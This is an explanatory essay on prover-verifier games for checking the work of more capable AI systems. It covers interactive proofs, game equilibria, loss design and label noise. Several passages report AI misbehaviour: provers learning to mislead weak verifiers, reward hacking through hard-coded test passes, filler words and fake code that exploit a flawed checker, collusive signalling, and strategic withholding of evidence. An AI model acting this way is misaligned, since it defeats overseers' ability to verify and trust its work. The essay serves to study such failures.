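# Misaligned incentives between provers and verifiers: when a training game rewards truth and when it rewards persuasion

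## Background: provers, verifiers and what counts as a proof

A prover-verifier game is a way of getting reliable answers from an AI system that is more capable than whoever checks it. The more capable system, the *prover*, sends messages to try to get a claim accepted. A weaker but trusted system or person, the *verifier*, reads them and makes the final decision. Researchers use these games to check finished work and to train the models that produce it. In training, the results depend heavily on what each player is rewarded for.

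The usual example is computer code. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a strong model that can in principle solve every one of a set of hard programming problems, but in a way that is difficult to follow or trust. A weaker model, which could not solve the problems itself, must judge whether a given program meets its specification.

Suppose the specification reads: given a day's room bookings, each with a start and an end time, return the largest number of rooms in use at once. The strong model submits a program and an explanation. The program's only flaw is that when one booking ends at 10:00 and another begins at 10:00, it counts two rooms instead of one, because it uses "greater than or equal to" where it should use "greater than". The verifier must answer yes or no to "does this code meet this specification?", and the *true label*, the correct answer whatever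 the verifier says, is no. Research on the problem uses bugs about this small. Hammond and Adam-Day had a language model insert errors into working programs, and the median change was seven single-character edits.

The specification does not mention rooms changing hands on the hour. A reader has to know that one meeting can follow another. Hammond and Adam-Day assume tasks of this kind, which rest partly on unstated knowledge of the world and which nobody can practically translate into a formal specification. Where someone can, the verifier's job is much easier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a code-writing model against Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust against formal specifications. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification, and eloquence makes no difference. (The person who wrote the formal specification may still have forgotten about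 10:00.)

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Pairing a prover with a weak verifier makes sense only if the verifier can check things it could not have found. Factoring is a clear example. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he found with the AI model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (30 years of work for a single graphics processor), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* Anyone can check the answer without trusting Weis or Claude by multiplying the factors, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. The factors are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check, however hard the evidence was to find.

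Nobody has proved that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Whether the two classes differ is an open question. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that they do. Particular problems can also turn out to be easier than people thought. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. So anyone who builds a prover-verifier game needs some reason to expect solving to be harder than checking in the task at hand.

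With code, errors are easier to prove than correctness. Two bookings, one from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 10:00 to 11:00, are a short certificate that the program is wrong, because the verifier can run the program on them and get 2 where the answer should be 1. No single run can show that the program is right for every possible list of bookings. A set of tests can't settle it either, since a test suite covers only some of the requirements in a specification, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. A prover that defends a program therefore usually has to offer an argument, which a weak verifier may judge badly.

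### Interactive proofs

The theory of such exchanges goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which contrasts proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class, where listeners may interrupt with questions. An *interactive proof* is the classroom kind. The prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has little, but the verifier can ask questions and toss coins that the prover does not see.

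A small version of one of their examples uses remainders after division by 7. When the square of any whole number from 1 to 6 is divided by 7, the remainder is always 1, 2 or 4. Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not the remainder of any square. The verifier picks a number from 1 to 6 at random, squares it and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it sends the prover the remainder of the square. On tails, it multiplies the square by 3 before sending the remainder. Then it asks how the coin fell. Heads always produces 1, 2 or 4, and tails always produces 3, 5 or 6, so a capable prover answers correctly every time.

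If the prover had made the same claim about 2, which would be false, tails would also have produced 1, 2 or 4, each as often as heads does. The message would contain no information about the coin, and the prover could only guess. The probability that a false claim survives twenty rounds is less than one in a million. Anybody can list the squares when the number is 7. If 7 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, whose factors the verifier does not know, nobody in 1985 had an efficient way to settle the question alone. The verifier's part of the exchange is still easy with a number that large.

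Two conditions define a proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day state them with explicit error rates, ε₁ and ε₂:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, the prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whatever prover it faces.

A protocol is *valid* if it meets both conditions and the two error rates add up to less than 1. The last requirement rules out verifiers whose decisions don't depend on the claim. A verifier that accepts 70% of true claims and 70% of false ones has error rates of 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to exactly 1.

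Completeness requires only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has seen yet. In the code case, a verifier without completeness rejects correct booking programs however well the prover explains them. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. A verifier is unsound if even one message can get it to accept the program with the 10:00 bug, even if it catches the bug after every other message. That message might be a confident paragraph about how carefully the program treats boundary cases. High accuracy therefore does not establish soundness. A verifier that is right 95% of the time about honest explanations may do far worse against a prover trained against it.

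Random errors are easy to reduce. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) note in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that the verifier can repeat the protocol many times and take a majority vote. If each run errs with probability one third, the majority of 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Repetition works because each run uses fresh coin tosses. It helps much less when the verifier is a neural network, since a network that misses the 10:00 case on one reading will probably miss it on the next.

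### From a proof system to a training game

In the classical theory, a mathematician writes down the verifier's procedure and proves that it is sound. Nobody knows how to write such a procedure for checking whether a program does what its users want. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting both players learn instead. The prover and verifier are neural networks, and a player's strategy is the setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Each player is trained only to improve its own reward, with no rule against misleading the verifier and no instructions about what the verifier should look for.

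In the version by Anil and colleagues, that number is a loss, which training tries to make small. The verifier reads the input and the prover's message and gives a probability that the answer is yes. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the true label. If the verifier is 90% confident that the booking program is correct, the prover's loss is about 0.11. The verifier's loss is also about 0.11 if the program is correct, but 2.30 if it has the bug. Their interests coincide on correct programs and conflict on faulty ones, so the prover is only *partly aligned* with the verifier.

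Training then adjusts the weights. Gradient methods calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. When the messages are text, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several explanations, each receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some designs have a single prover, and others have two that argue against each other in a debate. If training settles, it does so near an *equilibrium*, a point where no player would gain by changing its own strategy, but an equilibrium is not always a proof system.

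A small table with hypothetical figures shows why. Half of the programs that reach the verifier are correct. The prover can send fluent prose or a trace, which is a step-by-step run of the program on awkward inputs that the verifier can repeat. The verifier can require a trace that checks out or go by its general impression. The first number in each cell is the percentage of verdicts the verifier gets right, which is its reward. The second is the percentage of programs the verifier accepts, which is the prover's reward.

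| | Prover sends a trace | Prover sends fluent prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier insists on a trace** | 100, 50 | 50, 0 |
| **Verifier goes by impression** | 80, 60 | 55, 75 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. The top left cell is one, because switching alone would lower the verifier's payoff from 100 to 80 and the prover's from 50 to 0. The bottom right cell is another. A verifier that began to insist on traces while the prover kept sending prose would fall from 55 to 50, and a prover that began to send traces to an impressionable verifier would fall from 75 to 60. Two networks that reach this cell during training can stay there, with the verifier barely better than a coin toss. The prover also gets a higher payoff there than in the top left cell.

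In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will choose its best response. If the verifier leads and commits to insisting on traces, the prover does best to send them, and the verifier scores 100. If the verifier commits to judging by impression, the prover sends prose and the verifier scores 55. The verifier therefore insists on traces, which rules out the outcome where the prover sends prose and the verifier judges by impression.

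A *dominant strategy* is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Neither player has one in this table. Suppose the verifier cannot fully keep to its rule and accepts fluent prose 55% of the time, whether the program is correct or faulty. The prover's 0 in the top right cell becomes 55, and the verifier's score there stays at 50. Prose now earns the prover more in both rows, so it is the prover's dominant strategy. Commitment helps a verifier only if it can apply the rule it commits to, so moving first no longer helps here, and the verifier gets 50 or 55 depending on which rule it announces.

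Real networks have far too many possible strategies to list in a table. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also define local versions of the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, in which a strategy only has to do better than the alternatives within some region of the space of weights.

### Rewards from a judge, and reward hacking

Often only the prover learns, and its reward is the score that a test suite or an AI judge gives its output. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training against automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant method of post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

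*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the case of an AI judge in symbols. The model writes a response, the judge grades it against written criteria, and training raises the expected grade while penalising the model for drifting too far from where it started. The grade has three parts:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

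Noise in the judge's scores averages out over many responses, but bias remains. Bias includes extra marks for length, flattery and claims of correctness. Suppose one booking program deserves 6 points and comes with a plain note, while another deserves 5 but comes with a confident note that adds 2 points of bias. The judge scores them 6 and 7, so the update favours the worse program.

The general name for this is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is given, without doing the intended task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is very hard to meet. When all possible strategies are allowed, including randomised ones, a stand-in that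 ranks strategies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every strategy the same value. The result shows that damaging strategies exist, but not that training will find them.

Training is nonetheless good at finding them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes how an error that is rare in the original model's output can become common once something selects for high scores. If one explanation in a thousand fools the judge, a sample of a thousand has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a procedure that keeps the best-scoring explanation may select it. This can happen even if the model has no representation of the judge's weakness. The problem may also emerge late in training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with real quality at first, but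 the connection breaks down as the model moves towards unfamiliar kinds of output.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a gap in the training environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. A confident note that raises the judge's score exploits the reward. A program that found the file of expected answers and copied them would exploit the environment. Language models already do similar things with code. One example in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is models that write trivial or hard-coded solutions to pass unit tests.

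A prover rewarded for acceptance can therefore improve in two ways. It can submit more correct programs, with explanations that help the verifier see that they are correct, or it can get better at producing whatever this verifier accepts. Correcting the comparison sign may raise the acceptance rate by as much as writing a more reassuring paragraph about boundary cases, so the acceptance rate alone can't be used to tell which of the two the model has learned. If the paragraph is easier to learn than the correction, training will tend to produce the paragraph. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their own kind of training revolves around a powerful prover that learns, at least in part, to mislead a weaker verifier, and they warn that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.

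## What each player should be rewarded for

Hammond and Adam-Day define a prover-verifier game by four conditions, which cover what the players can do as well as what they are rewarded for. The booking programs can illustrate these conditions if the verifier instead answers "does this program have a bug?", so "yes" means the program is faulty. Half of the programs are faulty, and each of those returns a wrong number for at least one list of bookings. A list that exposes one faulty program may not expose another. The verifier can run a program on any list it receives and count the rooms itself, but it cannot search all possible lists.

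### The four conditions

Let σ be a set of strategies, one per player, and let L_v(σ) and L_p(σ) be the verifier's and prover's losses when all players follow σ. L_v* is the lowest loss the verifier could have under any set of strategies. The verifier's verdict is m, and the true label is y.

1. The deciding verifier's loss falls exactly as its accuracy rises: L_v(σ) ≤ L_v(σ′) if and only if the probability that m = y is at least as high under σ as under σ′.
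2. Verifiers cannot solve the task alone. When the provers send random messages, min L_v ≫ L_v*, where the minimum is over everything the verifiers could do.
3. Any prover could solve the task. If a prover gave the verdict itself at the start, then min L_v = L_v*, where the minimum is over everything that prover could do.
4. The players' objectives are not fully aligned. For at least one verifier, one prover and one pair σ and σ′, L_v(σ) > L_v(σ′) but L_p(σ) ≤ L_p(σ′).

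Tying the verifier's loss to accuracy gives at least one player an incentive to be correct. If the verifier were rewarded for agreeing with the prover, both could answer "yes" for every program. Half of the verdicts would be wrong, and neither player could get a higher reward by changing its answers.

Something close to this happens when developers train a model on its own majority vote. The model answers a question many times and earns reward for matching its most common answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, describe a run in which about 80% of the rewards were correct early on and 48% were correct some 260 steps later. The reward itself rose throughout. (On small sets of questions the method can help a lot. It took one model from 12.9% to 40.2% on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.)

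A verifier that could find the bugs on its own wouldn't need messages, so training wouldn't push either player to develop a way of proving anything. The verifier therefore has to be too weak to solve the problem alone but strong enough to check a proof. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this balance is hard to strike on toy problems. They expect it to be easier on problems with a huge search space, such as finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total, because a small network can't do the search but can add up the numbers.

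The prover's ability matters because no reward can make it reveal what it doesn't know. If it can't find the bug in a faulty program, its silence looks the same as its silence about a correct one. A prover that argues for wrong answers also needs to know the correct answer so that it can avoid it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives such a prover the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve each problem first.

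The prover and verifier must have different goals. If their goals are identical, the two can reach perfect accuracy without any checking, as the example below shows.

### How weak the fourth condition is

One pair of outcomes is enough to satisfy the fourth condition. A prover that gains from every wrong verdict meets it, and so does one that shares the verifier's interests on every program except one. Because the condition uses "≤" for the prover, even a prover with the same loss for every outcome qualifies. In a game with several provers, only one of them has to disagree with a verifier.

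Hammond and Adam-Day made the definition broad on purpose. They contrast their setting with research on AI control, which tries to guard against a maximally misaligned model. In their setting, the degree of alignment can vary from one input to the next. The drawback is that the definition also covers games in which the true answer doesn't prevail.

The conditions also don't guarantee that a proof exists. A prover can be right that a program is correct and still have no way to show it. Anil and colleagues therefore also assume that, for yes-or-no problems, there is a verifier that a prover can always convince of a "yes" when it is true and that no prover can convince of a "yes" when it is false. This is a strong assumption. According to Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, many classification problems have no such verifier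 when the size of the certificate is limited.

### One certificate and three prover rewards

Only "yes" has a certificate, which is a list of bookings on which the program fails. The prover can send the word "bug", the word "fine" or a list of bookings. Anil and colleagues analyse a simpler relative of this game, the binary erasure channel, in which the prover sees a single bit and can send one particular message only when the bit is 1.

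Suppose the prover is fully aligned, with the same loss as the verifier. It can say "bug" for faulty programs and "fine" for the rest, and the verifier can learn to trust these messages, so neither player ever errs. For a faulty program, the prover could instead send a list on which the program fails. That would also produce no errors, so the reward gives the prover no reason to prefer it, and the one-word code is easier to learn.

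Suppose a hostile prover replaces this one. If it swaps the two words, the verifier gets every program wrong. A prover that gains only when the verifier answers "yes" would say "bug" every time, and the verifier would judge every correct program to be buggy, which is a soundness error of 100%. Anil and colleagues found the same weakness in small networks they had trained with collaborative provers.

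Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this collusion with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain some sea and some sky. A classifier called Arthur sees only the part of the picture that a helpful prover, Merlin, selects. If Merlin shows sea whenever the picture contains a boat and sky whenever it contains an island, Arthur is always right without ever seeing a boat or an island. To prevent this, they add a hostile second prover, Morgana, whose selections Arthur can't tell from Merlin's. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur then does better to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat. Arthur isn't penalized for answering "don't know" when the selection came from Morgana, and *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this design, also treats abstaining as safe.

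They also produced the effect on census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one entry per person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the entry for sex. When Arthur's loss gave no weight to Morgana, Merlin signalled sex through other entries, revealing education for men and working hours for women. When Morgana's term made up about two thirds of the loss, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the same penalty. Nearly tripling the penalty stopped this, but accuracy dropped to 45%.

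A hostile prover does not expose every uninformative code, though. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The other has six pictures with a different piece of fruit in each, and one with all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so it carries no information about the class. Yet Merlin and Arthur can agree that fish means the first class and fruit means the second, and they will be right about 12 of the 14. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two pictures with six items. Low error against a hostile prover is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the messages are informative.

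Making the prover fully opposed to the verifier, so that its loss is the negative of the verifier's, prevents collusion but also stops the prover from sending anything useful. A failing list could only help the verifier, so the prover never sends one. Anything else it writes carries no information, because the verifier would learn to exploit any pattern. The verifier is back to the 50% it could manage alone. If it answers "no" whenever it has no failing list, it misses every bug but flags no correct programs. If it guesses at random, it makes each kind of error half the time. It also never sees a certificate during training, so it doesn't practice checking them.

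The remaining prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. This gives it an incentive to say "bug" about every program, so the word soon carries no information. A verifier that accepted the word alone 30% of the time would wrongly flag 30% of the correct programs, and it could lower its loss by ignoring the word. Once it does, the prover can get a "yes" only by providing a failing list. It can produce one for every faulty program and for no correct program, so the verifier makes no errors of either kind.

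In each pair of error rates in the table, the first number is the share of faulty programs that the verifier passes, and the second is the share of correct programs that it rejects. The hostile replacement in the last column gains from every wrong verdict. The middle row assumes the verifier answers "no" when it has no failing list.

| The prover gains when | What it sends | Errors with this prover | Errors with a hostile replacement |
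|---|---|---|---|
| the verdict is right | the word "bug" or "fine" | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| the verdict is wrong | nothing useful | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| the verdict is "yes" | a failing list, if there is one | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Only the aligned prover fails the fourth condition. Of the two that meet it, one leaves the verifier no better than a coin toss, and the other leads it to the truth every time.

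In the last row, the hostile replacement cannot make the verifier condemn a correct program, but it can let every bug through by withholding its failing lists. Soundness therefore protects only the "yes" verdicts. A "no" means that this prover showed no failing list, which suggests the program is correct only if the prover can find bugs and gains from showing them.

Depending on which player commits to a strategy first, training may still settle in a bad equilibrium where the prover sends no lists and the verifier ignores messages. The example also assumes that checking a list takes the verifier no effort, an assumption that economists often drop when they study advisers who have a stake in the decision.

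### The loss functions

The last of these rewards is the one in the game by Anil and colleagues. With x for the input, z for the prover's message and p_v for the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, the two losses, averaged over inputs and messages, are:

L_v = −log p_v(y | x, z)

L_p = −log p_v(y′ | x, z)

Here y′ is the label that the prover defends, which in a yes-or-no problem is always "yes".

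Let q be the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". For a faulty program, both players' losses are −log q. For a correct program, the prover's loss is still −log q, but the verifier's is −log(1 − q). In that case, raising q from any value lowers the prover's loss at a rate of 1/q and raises the verifier's at a rate of 1/(1 − q), so no message about a correct program can help both players.

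Strictly speaking, this verifier loss does not meet the first of the four conditions. Suppose one verifier always gives the true label a probability of 60%, while another gives it 99% on nine tenths of the inputs and 0.1% on the rest. If each draws its verdict from its stated probabilities, the first is right 60% of the time and the second 89%. But the first has the lower average loss, 0.51 compared with 0.70, because the logarithm makes the loss very large for confident mistakes. Both measures are at their best only when the verifier is always right and fully confident, which gives a loss of zero. A heavy penalty on confident mistakes is arguably an advantage for a verifier that has to resist a hostile prover.

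The prover would be better off if nobody could prove anything. Suppose the certificate works well, so that q is 0.99 for faulty programs and 0.01 for correct ones. The verifier's average loss is then 0.01. The prover's loss is 0.01 on the faulty programs and 4.61 on the correct ones, or 2.31 on average. If the messages carried no information and the verifier answered 50% every time, both players would have a loss of 0.69. The prover can act on this incentive only if it moves before the verifier does.

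The logarithm also determines where the training pressure goes. Anil and colleagues show that the gradient of each player's loss fades only as the verifier gives more probability to the label that player is rewarded for. Measured at the verifier's output, before the conversion to a probability, the prover's gradient has size 1 − q, which with the figures above is 0.01 on faulty programs and 0.99 on correct ones. So once the honest certificate works, nearly all of the remaining pressure trains the prover to make false claims convincing. This gives the verifier a hard test while it is still learning. If the verifier then stops learning and the prover doesn't, the same pressure trains the prover to find the verifier's remaining weaknesses.

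### When the labels are wrong

All of this depends on the verifier's loss using the true label. In training, the loss uses the data set's label, which Hammond and Adam-Day assume is the true one. The two often differ. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to wrong labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and to wrong reference answers in BIRD, a set of database questions. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

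Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm to the verifier's incentives. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, and that the verifier's real accuracy is a. Its accuracy as measured against the labels is then:

(1 − η)a + η(1 − a) = η + (1 − 2η)a

As long as η is below one half, this score rises with a, so a more accurate verifier still does better. With η = 0.2, a perfect verifier scores 80% and a coin toss scores 50%. The verifier should end up less confident, assigning "yes" a probability of 80% when it sees a failing list and 20% when it doesn't, but it still favors the correct answer in both cases.

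Label errors that follow a pattern are much worse than random ones. Suppose the labels come from a test suite that never includes one meeting directly after another. Every program whose only flaw is the 10:00 bug is then labeled "no bug". When the prover sends a list that exposes the bug and the verifier answers "yes", the verifier's loss goes up. The verifier learns to reject such lists, and the prover stops sending them. The verifier can then reach 100% accuracy against the labels while missing this bug every time. If the prover wrote the programs and were rewarded when they passed, the same bad labels would let it leave the bug in and still win acceptance.

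In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly by training language models on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and improvement stalled. When it was "python", the model wrote imitation code, invented the output and stopped doing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage.

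Errors do less damage when a model cannot trigger them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used a model's own wrong answers as labels. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these errors lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Nobody can find a verifier's mistakes by studying the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. The verifier could give identical scores in two worlds, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is not. The model trains only on the scores, so its training record has the same distribution in both worlds, and no monitor that reads the record can tell them apart.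 The same reasoning applies to a verifier that learns from labels, because the true answers never enter its training either. An audit helps because someone establishes the real answer for a sample of accepted responses. In the paper's experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend.

Another option is to write the verifier's procedure by hand, so that it needs no labels. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts learned prover-verifier games with self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed verifier. According to lecture slides from MIT, if no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above δ, and the model fails to convince the verifier with probability ε, then the model's answers are correct with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. With δ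 at 1% and ε at 5%, that is at least 94%.

For the booking programs, such a verifier would run each program on the list, count the rooms using a written rule, and compare the two numbers. It could not learn from bad labels to reject back-to-back meetings, but the written rule could contain the same mistake.

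## Who commits to a strategy first

In the booking example, a prover that gained from every "yes" led the verifier to the truth. That depended on the verifier going first. It learned to ignore the word "bug", and the prover then had to send failing lists. Anil and colleagues proved that with the same rewards, a prover that commits to its strategy before the verifier does can leave the verifier with no information.

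### Eight versions of one game

A strategy is again a full setting of a network's weights. In each version of the game, the prover chooses a strategy, the verifier chooses a strategy, and the players learn the problem instance, meaning one particular program and its label. These three events can happen in six orders if the players choose in turn, and in two more if they choose simultaneously. A player who chooses later knows what has already happened.

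Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound protocol (called "good" here and in the table) is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is good. Training can find a good protocol and then move away from it if it is not an equilibrium, and can settle on an incomplete or unsound protocol if it is one.

| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
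|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players together, instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | uninformative messages |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
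| Instance, both players together | no | no | trivial verifier |

These results hold for a simplified model. The prover is deterministic, so it always sends the same message about a given program. It sends only one message, and the verifier can't ask questions. The verifier mixes fixed yes-or-no rules, and the probability it outputs is the total weight on the rules that answer "yes". Both players can use constant strategies that ignore the program.

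The strongest assumption is again that one of the verifier's rules is perfect, meaning complete and sound without error. For the booking programs, this rule is to answer "yes" only to a list on which the program fails.

### A verifier that already knows the program

In four of the eight orders, the verifier chooses its weights after seeing the program. It can then adopt the rule "always answer yes" if the program is faulty and "always answer no" if the program is correct, so its loss is zero whatever message the prover sends.

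Even a very weak verifier can do this. Its loss already depends on the true label, so training only has to raise the probability of whichever answer lowers the loss, and the verifier doesn't have to find the bug. The rule it learns this way is useless for the next program. A network that memorizes the labels of a small training set has a milder form of the same problem.

Anil and colleagues also say that good protocols are not equilibria in these four games, but their argument shows only that bad equilibria exist. A verifier that uses the perfect rule has zero loss even when it knows the program, and no message can fool it, so neither player seems to gain by switching. The bad equilibria are still reason enough to avoid these versions.

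### When the prover leads

Now suppose that the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier responds with its own, and they see the program only after that. In this order, the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing, even though the verifier can adapt to whatever strategy the prover has chosen.

The proof takes four steps. Let q be the probability the verifier assigns to "yes" after reading a message, and let half of the programs be faulty.

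1. The verifier knows the prover's strategy and minimizes a logarithmic loss, so its best response is to be calibrated. Of the programs to which it gives a 30% chance of being faulty, 30% are faulty.
2. The average of q over all programs therefore equals the share that are faulty, which is ½. Messages can raise q for some programs and lower it for others, but they can't change the average.
3. The prover's loss is the average of −log q. This function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average: E[−log q] ≥ −log E[q] = log 2 ≈ 0.69.
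4. A prover that sends the same message every time leaves q at ½ and gets a loss of exactly log 2. Any message that changes the verifier's beliefs makes the loss higher.

The cause is an asymmetry in the logarithm. Raising q from ½ to 1 reduces the prover's loss by 0.69, while lowering it from ½ towards 0 increases the loss without limit. The next table shows what happens if the prover sends a failing list for some of the faulty programs and sends nothing for all the others.

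| Share of faulty programs exposed | Verifier's q after silence | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 9% | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite |

The more programs the prover sends lists for, the more reason the verifier has to suspect a program that comes without one. If the verifier can learn something from the program alone, the argument still applies within each group of programs that the verifier can't tell apart.

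Anil and colleagues prove the result with a smaller example, in which the prover sees one bit and must either always reveal it or always send a blank. Revealing the bit gives an infinite loss, because half the time the verifier becomes certain the answer is "no". Sending a blank gives a loss of only one bit. The good protocol, in which the prover reveals the bit, is therefore not an equilibrium, while always sending a blank is. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

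The general principle comes from an economics paper, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), about a sender who commits to a way of disclosing information to a rational receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the receiver's updated beliefs must average to the initial belief, and that this is the only restriction on them. The sender does best to disclose nothing if the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief (its graph curves downward), and everything if it is convex.

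The flooding result therefore depends on the prover's reward as well as on the order of play. With a reward of q, a leading prover would average ½ whatever it disclosed, so it would be indifferent. With a reward of q², full disclosure would earn ½ and silence only ¼, so the prover would reveal every bug. Anil and colleagues mention that other convex loss functions could replace the logarithm, but any strictly convex loss gives a leading prover the same reason to stay silent. (A judge that convicts whenever its belief passes a threshold gives the sender a reason to disclose part of what it knows.)

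### When the verifier leads

If the verifier commits before anyone sees the program, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

Suppose the verifier commits to the perfect rule. The prover can then get a "yes" for a faulty program by sending a failing list, but nothing it sends will get a "yes" for a correct program. The verifier therefore answers every program correctly with zero loss, so it has no reason to change its rule. The prover has no better response either, which makes the protocol an equilibrium.

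For the converse, suppose the verifier gives some weight to an unsound rule. Then there is a correct program for which some message makes q positive. The prover moves later, so it will find and send that message, and the verifier will have a positive loss of −log(1 − q) on that program. If the verifier instead gives weight to an incomplete rule, there is a faulty program for which no message raises q to 1, so the loss on that program is also positive. As long as those programs sometimes occur, the verifier's average loss is above zero. It could reduce the loss to zero by committing to the perfect rule, so its current strategy is not part of an equilibrium.

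For example, suppose the verifier commits to q = 0.99 after a failing list and q = 0.3 after the word "bug". The prover sends failing lists for the faulty programs and "bug" for the correct ones, and the verifier's average loss is 0.18. If the verifier lowers q after "bug" to 0.01, its average loss drops to 0.01. A verifier that leads can count on the prover to keep exposing faulty programs after the change, because only a failing list now gets a confident "yes".

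The model gives the same result whether the prover sees the program before or after choosing its strategy, because choosing the best message for each program separately produces the best overall strategy. The order can matter for a real network, because its weights may not be able to represent the best message for every program at once.

Ties create a technical problem. The perfect rule gives "yes" a probability of zero for correct programs, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does. A prover that chooses its whole strategy at once therefore gains nothing by sending lists for the faulty programs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, from a weak one, in which it breaks them against the leader. The theorem requires the strong version here, while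 Hammond and Adam-Day use the weak one in their general definition. The problem disappears if the verifier keeps its probabilities between 1% and 99%. A failing list then reduces the prover's loss on a faulty program from 4.61 to 0.01.

Later work has extended the theorem. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for a single prover model that argues for correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier's loss can be any function that is lowest only when its score matches the solution's correctness. The prover's reward must rank every solution that fits its role above every solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, it must favor the more convincing ones. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for a game in which a translator rewrites a solver's solution for the verifier. When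 the solver's answer is wrong, both the faithful and the sneaky translator are in effect trying to trick the verifier, but the equilibria are still complete and sound, and the translations are faithful to the solver's solutions.

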